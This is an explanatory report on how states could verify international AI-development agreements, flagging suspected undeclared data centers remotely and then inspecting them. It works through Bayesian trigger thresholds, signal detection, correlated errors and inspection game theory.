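# Two-stage verification of AI agreements: remote warning signs followed by on-site inspection

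## What two-stage verification is and what it would look for

Two-stage verification is a method of checking whether states are keeping to an agreement when one of them may be hiding something. A state or an international body first looks for warning signs from a distance, using sources such as satellite images, electricity data and trade records. Inspectors then visit the few places that look suspicious. Arms control treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons contain versions of this method, and researchers have more recently proposed it for agreements that would limit AI development.

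Verifiers of an AI agreement would look for data centers. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialized chips, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are easier to control than the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, because chips are physical objects. Anyone can copy an algorithm onto a disk, but hiding fifty thousand chips requires a building and a power line, and many people would know about it.

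### A suspicious building

Suppose two rival states agree to declare every large AI computing site on their territory and to open those sites to monitoring. A year later, analysts in one state notice a long, windowless building in the other, beside a river and at the end of a new high-voltage line. The substation looks large enough to supply about 100 megawatts. The other state's declaration lists nothing at that location. If the building is a large AI computing site, as the analysts fear, it is an undeclared facility, meaning one that the agreement required the state to report but that it did not.

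The computing capacity of such a building is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a data center chip made by the American company Nvidia, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. If each H100 takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 100-megawatt supply would support around 70,000 of them. Running at half their rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in about eight hours. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit altogether any training run above that total. The analysts do not yet know what the building is, so they have reason to find out quickly.

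A flag is a remote sign or combination of signs that marks a site as suspect. It comes from national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, which need no permission from the observed state. A flag alone proves little, because aluminum smelters, battery factories and bitcoin mines also draw large amounts of power, as do ordinary cloud data centers with few AI chips.

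Analysts then look for other evidence that a data center would explain much better than a smelter. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the likely sources: infrared images that show waste heat, customs records with more chip imports than a region's declared sites could use, large purchases of hardware, and insiders willing to talk. A good estimate of the energy reaching the building would also give a rough figure for the computing done there, though the paper cautions that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. It also lists ways to defeat each method. A violator could build underground, place the data center inside a power plant where heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention, or pump the heat into a large body of water. The river in this example might serve that purpose.

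If the suspicion remains, the state can ask for clarification. An honest government can often settle the matter at this stage with photographs, an electricity contract or an informal invitation to visit. But the request reveals something about what the asking state's satellites can detect, and it gives a guilty government time to start moving equipment.

If the answer is unconvincing, one state (the requesting state) formally requests an inspection on the territory of another (the inspected state). The trigger threshold is how strong suspicion must be before a state makes a request or an inspection body sends a team. Most designs include some check between the request and the visit. An approval rule, such as a vote, determines whether the inspection goes ahead, and an inspection quota may cap how many inspections a state must accept in a given period.

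The second stage is an on-site inspection. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site, declared or not, is called a challenge inspection. It usually takes place at another state's request, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to ask for one. To protect military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement, the two sides negotiate limits on what inspectors may see, an arrangement known as managed access. Inspectors might count server racks and read the serial numbers on a sample of chips without connecting anything to the machines. According to Wasil and colleagues, the aim is to give inspectors enough access to rule out a forbidden training run, but not enough to learn exactly what the computers are doing.

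The last stage is a finding. Inspectors can close the case if they find a hall full of smelting equipment, or establish a violation if they find 70,000 undeclared chips. Many findings would be less clear, such as an empty hall with 100 megawatts of unused power and fresh marks on the floor where racks may have stood. The inspected state may also refuse entry. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, note that other parties could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach of procedure. Without such a provision, a violator's best option at this stage would be to refuse entry.

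*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches a similar sequence for an agreement between the United States and China on declaring large training runs. A joint technical secretariat receives records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and requests managed access when the evidence suggests noncompliance. A mismatch in the records can trigger a request, as can a building seen in a photograph.

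### Why the stages are separate

The case for splitting the work is mostly about cost, which some invented numbers help illustrate. Suppose the inspected state has 2,000 industrial sites with enough power for a large data center, and two of them conceal one. The base rate, the share of candidate sites that are violating the agreement, is then one in a thousand. Using remote signs, analysts flag 41 sites, including one of the two hidden data centers. The other 40 sites comply with the agreement, so their flags are false alarms. The hidden data center that analysts didn't flag is a missed violation. That term also covers a violating site that is flagged but never inspected, or that inspectors visit and wrongly clear.

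Visiting all 2,000 sites would in principle find both data centers, while visiting only the 41 finds one but takes about a fiftieth as many visits. Whether the smaller search is better depends on how much harm a missed violation does and how much a needless visit costs.

Inspection visits carry security and political risks as well as financial costs. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness needed to demonstrate its compliance would also make it less secure. Inspectors who walk through a data center learn which chips the country has and how many, how it cools and guards them, and perhaps who uses them. Daley goes further, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, and argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value, while every effort to limit the exposure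 leaves some doubt about compliance. Managed access shifts the balance between assurance and exposure but doesn't remove the tradeoff. A visit also amounts to a public accusation, which does lasting political damage if the suspected data center turns out to be a battery factory.

Remote observation has few of these drawbacks. A satellite can observe a whole country without its consent, and each additional image costs little. But the evidence is often ambiguous. According to Harack and colleagues, a state can learn the broad shape of another's activities without its cooperation, such as its investment in computing and power supply. It cannot reliably learn the details of the computations themselves. A state that stopped at the first stage would therefore be left with suspicions it could neither confirm nor dismiss.

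Two-stage verification can only work as well as the remote warning signs that trigger inspections. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as supplements, less robust than the six main layers of verification they propose. Three of those layers rely on equipment in or around the chips, and the other three on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. In their view, a first stage that used only satellite images would rely on one of the weaker tools available.

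How well remote signs work also depends on the size of the site. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, which means small sites need checking too. The draft by Scher and colleagues also covers small sites, banning concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw about 11 kilowatts at full load, too little to stand out in the electricity use of an office block. For groups of chips that small, remote signs like those in the example are close to useless, and a regime would have to depend on tracking chips from the factory onward or on someone reporting them. However, sixteen chips would need about four years to perform the 10^24 operations that the building by the river could manage in a working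 day. The best argument for looking from above is that the sites that are easiest to spot could also break a limit fastest.

### Three different suspicions

Calling a building suspicious can mean that it holds AI chips, that the state should have declared it, or that the agreement forbids the work inside. These claims are easy to confuse, but different evidence would settle each one.

Remote monitors have to infer whether a building holds AI chips from power, heat, cooling equipment and deliveries. An inspector who is allowed to open a few racks can usually tell on the spot.

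Whether the state should have declared the building depends on the terms of the agreement and on how many chips the building holds. A hall with 500 H100s outside a monitored facility would clearly violate the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to the use of thousands of chips over several months, and an agreement of that scope would not cover the same hall. Inspectors who have found AI chips may therefore still have to count them, convert different models into H100-equivalents, and perhaps decide whether two neighboring buildings on one network count as a single site. This work requires more access than a brief look inside, and an inspected state has more reason to resist granting it.

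Whether the agreement forbids the work is by far the hardest question to settle. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers (inference), and most proposed limits treat the two very differently. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither. A person cannot tell by looking at a rack of servers whether its work is above or below such a threshold. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect unauthorized training. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification would be hardest at a concealed site, because nobody will have installed trusted monitoring equipment there beforehand.

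An agreement can avoid much of this difficulty by treating failure to declare a site as a violation in itself. Inspectors at the building by the river would then not need to know what the 70,000 chips had been computing, because the undeclared chips would be a violation even if they had spent the year forecasting the weather. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any restriction on AI research can be evaded by doing the prohibited work on computing power that nobody effectively monitors. A large undeclared site therefore undermines the other limits, whatever it is running on the day of the visit.

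Two-stage verification is chiefly a tool for finding hidden data centers, so it covers only part of what an AI agreement would need to check. Baker and colleagues distinguish this search from making sure that known data centers have no unreported uses and confirming that their reported uses follow the rules. Those two tasks require continuous monitoring at the known sites.

### Whether any such agreement exists

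As of early December 2026, no AI agreement with inspections of this kind is in force. The United States and China, which any serious limit would have to include, have agreed on much less. After a September summit in Washington, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the two governments would create a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency, lists the same two items.

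The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how that would work in practice. Two-stage verification would be poorly suited to this commitment, because inspectors can't tell from power lines or cooling towers whether a person approved a strike. The two leaders plan to meet again in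 mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Other steps in 2026 are closer in subject, but none is an agreement between states to accept inspectors. The accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September provides for independent audits, but it is voluntary and domestic (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In the same month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), but their call is not binding. Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on the tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the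 US frontier*, 2026).

Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and the autumn's diplomacy gives little reason to think that has changed. The technical work is also unfinished. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues say that some verification mechanisms are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

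## Decision theory: how strong a suspicion should trigger an inspection

A state that has flagged a site can make two mistakes. It can inspect a site that complies with the agreement, or leave alone one that violates it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a rule for setting the trigger threshold. The state weighs each mistake by how likely and how harmful it is, and inspects if leaving the site alone looks worse. The algebra is short, and most of the difficulty is in estimating the likelihoods and harms.

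In the earlier example, a state has 2,000 candidate sites, two of them in violation. Suppose a remote flag catches 90% of violating sites and wrongly marks 2% of compliant ones. These numbers are illustrative, and measured error rates may be quite different, but 2,000 candidates is plausible. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a rule covering every data center above about 5 megawatts would apply to hundreds or thousands of them, most without any AI chips.

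### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' theorem describes how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. The simplest version uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

With two violating sites among 2,000, the odds that a site is violating before any flag are 2 to 1,998, or 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the flag appears at violating sites than at compliant ones, which here is 90% divided by 2%, or 45. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22, that a flagged site is violating.

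Counting sites gives the same answer. On average, analysts flag 1.8 of the two violating sites and 40 of the 1,998 compliant ones, so about 4% of the roughly 42 flags are correct. A flagged site is 43 times as likely to be in violation as it was before the flag, but it is still probably compliant.

Such results are normal when the thing sought is rare. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered screening employees for spies with a lie detector, at the same base rate of one in a thousand. Even with a test more accurate than polygraphs are in practice, catching 80% of the spies would mean wrongly accusing about 200 loyal employees for each spy caught. The report found that the base rate affects this ratio far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold does.

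By that standard the flag in the example is very good, with only 22 false alarms for each violator. The report scores accuracy from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), and its hypothetical polygraph scored 0.90. Under the same statistical assumptions, the flag would score about 0.99. A flag that scored only 0.90 and was set to catch 90% of violating sites would also mark around 600 compliant ones.

A good verification system can have a low share of correct flags. If every state complied, every flag would be a false alarm. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) made a related point about the American demand for unambiguous evidence of Soviet compliance. In his simple model, a scheme that produces more ambiguous evidence can still be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms.

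### The threshold formula

Call the cost of visiting a compliant site N, for a needless visit, and the cost of leaving a violating site unvisited M, for a miss. If a flagged site is violating with probability p, then inspecting it carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × N, and leaving it alone carries an expected cost of p × M. Inspection is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × N

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M gives the threshold formula:

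p / (1 − p) > N / M

The left side is the odds of a violation given the flag. A state should therefore inspect when those odds exceed the loss from a needless visit divided by the loss from a miss. In the example the odds are 1 to 22, so inspection is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 22 times as bad as a needless visit. A government that considers a miss 50 times as bad should visit all 42 flagged sites. If it considers a miss 10 times as bad and can't tell one flag from another, it should visit none.

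Medicine has the same formula for deciding when a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should treat anyway. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 article by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it as a rule that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If B/H is 22, the threshold is about 4%, which matches the share of flags that are right.

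For comparison, *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) discusses thresholds of 5% and 2% for following up a suspicious mammogram. By the formula, the 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 2% threshold implies that it is 49 times as bad. Evidence as strong as the flag in the example would lead a doctor to follow up under the 2% threshold but not under the 5% threshold.

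### What the two costs contain

A needless visit probably does more harm by exposing secrets than by using up travel money and staff time. Daley lists what a monitor could learn while checking a large computing site: how quickly the state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. Some of the harm may come later, since a rival can store what it collects and analyze it again with better AI. The harm also varies by site. Some large data centers run a government's classified networks, as Scher and Thiergart point out, and a needless visit to one of those would do far more harm than a visit to a battery factory.

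Each mistaken visit also reduces goodwill, so a wrongly accused state will be slower to cooperate with the next request. The fortieth needless visit may therefore do much more harm than the first, although the formula gives them equal weight. Mistaken visits also waste time, because the operator may have to halt its work and inspectors who are busy at one site can't respond to a better flag elsewhere.

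The two states don't share these costs equally. If inspectors learn a secret, the inspected state loses and the requesting state may gain. A requesting state that counted only its own costs would therefore set a lower threshold than one that counted both states' costs. This is one reason to let an international body make the decision or to subject it to an approval rule.

The harm from a miss includes the hidden site's forbidden training, the advantage it gives the violator, and any danger from the resulting model. It also includes damage to the agreement, because other members have less reason to comply if a violator gets away with it. But the formula should count only the harm that an inspection could still prevent. Daley observes that detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning." The building by the river could break the proposed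 training limit within a working day, while arranging an inspection could take days or weeks.

If 60% of the harm is already done by the time inspectors arrive, a visit prevents only 40% of it. To justify going, the total harm from a violation would then have to be about 56 times the cost of a needless visit, instead of 22 times. Djulbegovic and colleagues make the same adjustment for treatments that only partly work. Slow inspections therefore require stronger evidence, but waiting for that evidence takes more time, so it would be better to shorten the delay.

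### Strong flags and weak ones

Flags vary in strength, though they have so far been treated here as either present or absent. Analysts will have one site that looks almost certain to be a data center, several that look odd, and many that barely qualify as suspicious. Signal detection theory deals with such graded evidence. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists later adopted it.

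In the standard model, each site has a score for how suspicious it looks. Violating sites tend to score higher than compliant ones, but the two groups overlap, and analysts must pick a cutoff for inspection somewhere in the overlap. A lower cutoff catches more violators but produces more false alarms. Only evidence that better separates the two groups can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. In an illustration that Swets and colleagues give for mammograms, lowering the threshold from 5% to 2% raises the number of cancers found from 80 in 100 to 95, and false alarms from 20 in 100 healthy women to 50.

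The theory also gives the best place for the cutoff. Swets and colleagues report a formula from 1954 that, in the terms used here, puts it at the point where

likelihood ratio = (odds against a violation before the flag) × (N / M)

This is the threshold formula rearranged, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Its likelihood ratio is that of the weakest site that still qualifies, not the average for all flagged sites. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the 42 flagged sites in the example have an average likelihood ratio of 45, but the weakest has a ratio of only about 3.6. The odds that this site is violating are around 1 to 275.

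A state that can rank its flags should therefore not use 22 as the threshold for visiting the whole list. If a miss is as bad as 22 needless visits, the state should visit only the six or so sites with the strongest flags, which would include any given violator about 70% of the time. If a miss is as bad as 100 needless visits, it should visit about 20 sites, and if 1,000, nearly 100. These figures assume that the evidence follows bell curves. Real evidence may be less smooth, but the average flag will still be stronger than the weakest one.

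A state can also set more than one threshold. Swets and colleagues suggest matching a series of actions to a series of probabilities. *A Framework for Analyzing Safeguards Alarms and Response Decisions* (Al-Ayat, Judd and McCord, 1982) compares several responses to a nuclear safeguards alarm after assessing whether theft, a hoax or an error caused it. For AI sites, a request for clarification is less burdensome than a visit, so weaker evidence can justify it.

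### Adding the inspection's own errors

Inspectors make mistakes too. Suppose an inspection correctly identifies 95% of the violating sites it visits and wrongly condemns 0.5% of the compliant ones. If the errors of the inspection are independent of the errors of the flag, the rates for the two stages simply multiply:

chance of catching a violator = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

chance of condemning a compliant site = 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001

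Analysts flag an average of 1.8 violating sites per round, and inspectors confirm 1.71 of them. Inspectors also visit 40 compliant sites and wrongly condemn an average of 0.2, or one every five rounds. About 90% of the sites they condemn are therefore violators, compared with 4% of the sites analysts flag. However, the chance of catching a given violator falls from 90% to about 86%, because a violator now escapes if either stage misses it. The chance of catching both violators is only 73%.

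Visiting every site would not fix this. Inspectors who went to all 2,000 would on average find 1.9 of the two violators but wrongly accuse ten compliant sites, so only 16% of their accusations would be right. Screening first saves visits, which was the main argument for two stages earlier, and when the base rate is low it also makes the final accusation much more trustworthy.

The National Research Council describes the same sequence in medicine, where a cheap, moderately accurate test such as a mammogram comes before a more accurate but more invasive one such as a biopsy. Doctors usually set the first test to catch most true cases and rely on the second to remove the false alarms. In screening for spies, according to the Council, a first test with a low threshold for suspicion leads to a very large number of expensive investigations, while one with a high threshold misses most of the spies.

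One possible solution is to add another independent test before the expensive stage, which could be a request for clarification. If honest governments can clear up 80% of false alarms with documents and photographs, while violators explain away real ones 10% of the time, the 42 flags fall to about ten. The odds that each remaining site is violating rise to about 1 to 5. The overall chance of catching a given violator drops to 77%, because each added stage is another chance to escape.

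A site that analysts flagged and inspectors then cleared still has about a 1 in 440 chance of being in violation, more than twice the base rate, compared with about 1 in 9,800 for a site that analysts never flagged. The National Research Council worried about officials who treated anyone who passed a polygraph as cleared, and a government could make the same mistake with a site that has passed one inspection.

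### When visits are limited

Now suppose the agreement allows only 20 inspections a year. If missing a violator is worse than making 22 needless visits, all 42 flags warrant an inspection, but inspectors can visit fewer than half. If nothing distinguishes one flag from another, the state has to choose at random, and its chance of visiting and correctly identifying a given violator falls from 86% to about 41%.

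Ranking the flagged sites by suspicion recovers most of the loss. Under the bell-curve assumption, the 20 most suspicious sites include a given violator about 84% of the time, and the overall chance that it is both selected and caught on inspection is 79%. When the inspection quota is tight, ranking the flags better may improve detection more than a few extra visits would.

Once a government considers a miss about 100 times as bad as a needless visit, a cap of 20 visits determines the threshold, which is then the strength of the twentieth-strongest flag. A government that puts the ratio at 100 wants to visit about 20 sites anyway, while one that puts it at 1,000 wants nearly 100 visits but can make only 20. They disagree about how dangerous a hidden data center is, but they send inspectors to the same 20 sites. The ratio matters again only when it is so low, or the evidence so weak, that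 the state would rather leave some visits unused.

A binding cap also means that the main drawback of a needless visit is losing the chance to inspect another suspect site. Flags arrive throughout the year, so a state that has used its 20 visits by June can't respond to a strong flag in October. States should therefore demand more evidence in January than in December, and keep some visits in reserve.

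### Unknown base rates and disputed costs

The analysis so far assumed that two sites in 2,000 were violating the agreement. The answer depends heavily on the true figure, which nobody will know. The table keeps the same flag, treats all flags alike and ignores the quota.

| Base rate | Share of flags that are right | Cost ratio (M/N) needed to justify a visit | Visit if the ratio is 10? | If it is 100? | If it is 1,000? |
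|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 222 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 22 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 2.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tenfold error in the base rate has almost exactly the same effect as a tenfold error in the cost ratio. Two governments can therefore agree on whether to inspect even if one thinks violations are rare but disastrous and the other thinks they are common but less serious.

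The base rate also depends on which buildings count as candidate sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as a violation needs less computing, more buildings could hold it, and each becomes harder to tell from an ordinary one. If the candidate list grew from 2,000 to 20,000 while the number of violators stayed at two, the same flag would produce 400 false alarms, and the example would move to the top row of the table.

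Analysts can at least set an upper limit on the base rate by counting chips. If a state's imports and production leave 200,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, it can't be hiding more than two sites with 70,000 each. The limit is tighter when the records are more complete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

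The base rate of violations may also depend on the threshold. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a state that doesn't know whether its treaty partner will violate regardless, comply regardless, or comply only if it fears detection. With the last type of partner, a lower threshold could deter some violations and catch a larger share of those that remain. A fixed base rate leaves out this deterrent effect.

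Disputes about costs are harder to settle with better data. The National Research Council declined to recommend a numerical cost-benefit analysis for polygraph screening. It saw no scientific basis for measuring things as different as staff morale and a slightly higher chance of catching a spy on the same scale, and thought reasonable people could disagree widely about their value. Secrets, goodwill and the danger of an unmonitored AI model are at least as hard to compare. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, treats the acceptable level of risk as a political settlement, where technical evidence can narrow the range of options but not determine the outcome.

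Every threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody states it. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that medical decision makers are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio behind their choices, or are unaware of it. An outsider can sometimes infer the ratio from what a decision maker does. A state that inspects every flag in the example is acting as if a miss is at least 22 times as bad as a needless visit, whatever its officials say. Negotiators may find it easier to argue about that number than about adequate verification in general.

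When estimates of M are very large, the flags no longer affect the decision. In the example, a government that considers a miss more than about 9,800 times as bad as a needless visit should inspect even unflagged sites, and only a quota keeps inspectors from going everywhere. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that governments find it hard to set worst cases aside when a technology could have grave consequences, and names avoiding worst-case thinking as a mark of good verification. Officials may also let the gravity of a violation raise their estimate of its probability, which counts the stakes twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar double counting in medicine, when the same bad outcome enters both the probability of disease and the harm of leaving it untreated.

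### Errors that the evidence shares

The most dangerous assumption is probably independence. The calculation relied on it when multiplying the error rates of the two stages, and analysts rely on it earlier whenever they combine several remote signs into one flag.

Suppose the flag's likelihood ratio of 45 comes from two signs, high power use and waste heat, each with a ratio of about 6.7. Multiplying them is correct only if each sign adds new information. But a data center that draws 100 megawatts will give off about 100 megawatts of heat whether it holds AI chips or ordinary cloud servers. If the heat adds no information beyond the power use, the true ratio is 6.7, and a miss would have to be about 150 times as bad as a needless visit, rather than 22 times, to justify an inspection. Swets and colleagues point out more generally that including the same information twice distorts the final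 probability.

Analysts who search through many signs can also underestimate how often a compliant site will show several by chance. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that tracks 1,000 traits, each of which an innocent person matches 0.5% of the time, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has about a 1 in 10^35 chance of matching 15 particular traits but about a 1 in 4,400 chance of matching at least 15 of the 1,000, so the system would flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. The same problem can arise with far fewer signs. If analysts watch for 20 independent signs, each present at 5% of compliant sites, and flag any site with three or more, they will wrongly flag about 150 of the 1,998 compliant sites. An analyst who calculated the odds for only the three signs seen at one site would expect that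 combination at one compliant site in 8,000.

Shared errors between the flag and the inspection do the most damage to innocent states. Medical researchers usually assume independent tests, partly because it keeps the mathematics simple, as *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* acknowledges. When the assumption fails, the product needs a correction. A paper on testing sheep for an intestinal disease, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives the standard form, which for condemning a compliant site becomes

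chance of condemning a compliant site = (0.02 × 0.005) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two stages err on the same sites, and is zero when their errors are independent. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives its upper limit, which in this example is 0.0049. In that worst case, analysts flag every compliant site that inspectors would wrongly condemn. The chance of condemning a compliant site rises from 0.0001 to 0.005, and the expected number of wrongful accusations rises from 0.2 to ten. The share of final accusations that are correct falls from 90% to about 15%. Inspectors would wrongly condemn a quarter of the compliant sites they visit, even though their error rate across all compliant sites is only 0.5%.

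Even with a much milder overlap, where inspectors wrongly condemn 5% of the compliant sites that analysts flag, fewer than half of all accusations are right. The chance of catching a violator stays between 85% and 90% whatever the overlap, so a government that judged the system only by the violators it caught would not notice the false accusations.

The same thing can mislead both stages. A weather bureau's supercomputer has power and cooling equipment that looks like an AI site's from above, and it may have similar racks, cables and processors inside. Both stages may also rely on the same mistaken informant. Inspectors who have read the analysts' report may see what they expect to see. The National Research Council notes that examiners who know their colleagues' conclusions will agree with one another more often, but the final judgment will probably be less accurate.

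An error rate measured at ordinary buildings is therefore a poor guide to how inspectors will perform at suspicious ones. Tests of inspectors should include compliant sites that look suspicious. During real visits, it would help to collect evidence that satellites can't supply, such as chip serial numbers, and to have someone who hasn't seen the original flag judge it. But some of the team need to know what prompted the inspection. If the flag was waste heat from the east wing, inspectors who don't know that may spend their limited hours in the west wing.

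## Game theory: inspectors and violators who anticipate each other

A government that wants to hide a data center can work out how its rival picks sites to inspect, and build accordingly. The threshold formula can't describe this behavior because it treats the chance of a violation as fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a tumor, which doesn't change shape when a hospital lowers its threshold for a biopsy. Game theory can describe an adversary who adapts, because it studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. An inspection game is a model in which an inspector has too few inspections to check everything and another party may gain by breaking the rules.

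### A threshold that the other side knows

Suppose analysts flag every unexplained building that draws more than 50 megawatts. A violator who knows this can build two 45-megawatt halls some distance apart. The flag in the 2,000-site example caught 90% of violating sites, but it might catch almost none if violators know the rule. Analysts would still flag about 40 compliant sites, so inspectors would stay busy and might not notice that the flag was missing violators.

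Keeping the threshold secret helps only for a while. Each visit shows the other side one more site that looked suspicious enough to inspect, and after a few years the list of visits would roughly reveal the rule.

A better remedy is to inspect some sites below the threshold at random, choosing from the few that would suit a violator. If only 50 buildings fall just under the threshold and could hold a large data center, 11 random visits would give each a 22% chance of inspection. Spreading 20 visits over all of the nearly 2,000 unflagged sites would give each only a 1% chance, which is too low to deter a violator. The violator could retreat to smaller buildings, but it would then gain less computing power, so a smaller risk of inspection would be enough to deter it. The inspector aims to leave no hiding place that is clearly better than the others.

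### How likely detection has to be

Take a state that is deciding whether to cheat. If nobody detects the violation, the state gains something. If inspectors catch it, it ends up worse off than if it had complied, and the size of that loss is the penalty. Cheating has an expected value of

(1 − chance of detection) × gain − chance of detection × penalty

This is negative, so that cheating doesn't pay, when

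chance of detection > gain / (gain + penalty)

The chance of detection here covers the whole process, from the flag to the inspectors' finding. It has to exceed 20% if the gain is 1 and the penalty is 4, and 50% if the gain is as large as the penalty. The last column of the table shows how many of the 42 flagged sites in the example inspectors would have to visit. It assumes that they choose sites at random, that 90% of violating sites are flagged, and that inspectors recognize 95% of the violating sites they visit.

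| Gain | Penalty | Chance of detection needed | Random visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | Even 42 would be too few |

The quota of 20 visits considered earlier gives a 41% chance of detection, which is enough only for the top row.

A decisive lead in AI would move a state down this table. If being a few months ahead brought lasting military or economic dominance, the gain would far exceed any ordinary sanction. The penalty might also shrink, because a state with that much power could resist or outlast punishment by the others. A government that believed this might cheat even if inspectors visited every flagged site, but it would be much easier to deter if it expected its rivals to catch up within a year.

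Whether an inspector should choose targets at random depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* examines an inspector who divides effort between two parties and may miss violations. If each extra unit of effort raises the chance of detection by more than the last, the inspector should pick one party at random and concentrate on it. If each extra unit adds less than the last, the inspector should spread the effort over both, with no randomness. A team that needs two days of negotiation before it sees a server rack probably faces increasing returns, and would do better to inspect a few sites thoroughly.

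### A few inspections over many events

In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should distribute a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events. One of his examples was a nuclear test ban, where the events are seismic tremors that might be explosions. For AI, the events could be the flags raised over a year.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes the basic game. The violator can cheat at most once, at an event of its choice, and sees each inspection as it happens. An inspection at the event where the violator cheats always catches the violation. In Dresher's version, the inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one, and 0 if the violator never cheats. The violator's score is the negative of the inspector's.

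The smallest case has two events and one inspection. The table gives the inspector's score.

| | Violator cheats at the first event | Violator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the first event | +1 | −1, because it can cheat safely at the second |
| Save the inspection | −1 | 0, because the inspector will check the second |

An inspector who always checks the first event loses, because the violator waits. One who always saves the inspection also loses, because the violator cheats at once. Suppose instead that the inspector checks the first event with probability p. A violator who cheats immediately then expects (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. A violator who waits expects p, because the second event is safe only if the inspector has already used the inspection. The inspector does best by making the two equal:

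1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3

The violator now expects a gain of 1/3 whatever it does, instead of 1 against a predictable inspector. By similar reasoning, the violator should cheat at the first event a third of the time. Over nine rounds, the inspector would on average catch one violation and miss four, and the violator would comply in the other four. The inspector usually saves the inspection because it deters the violator only until it is used.

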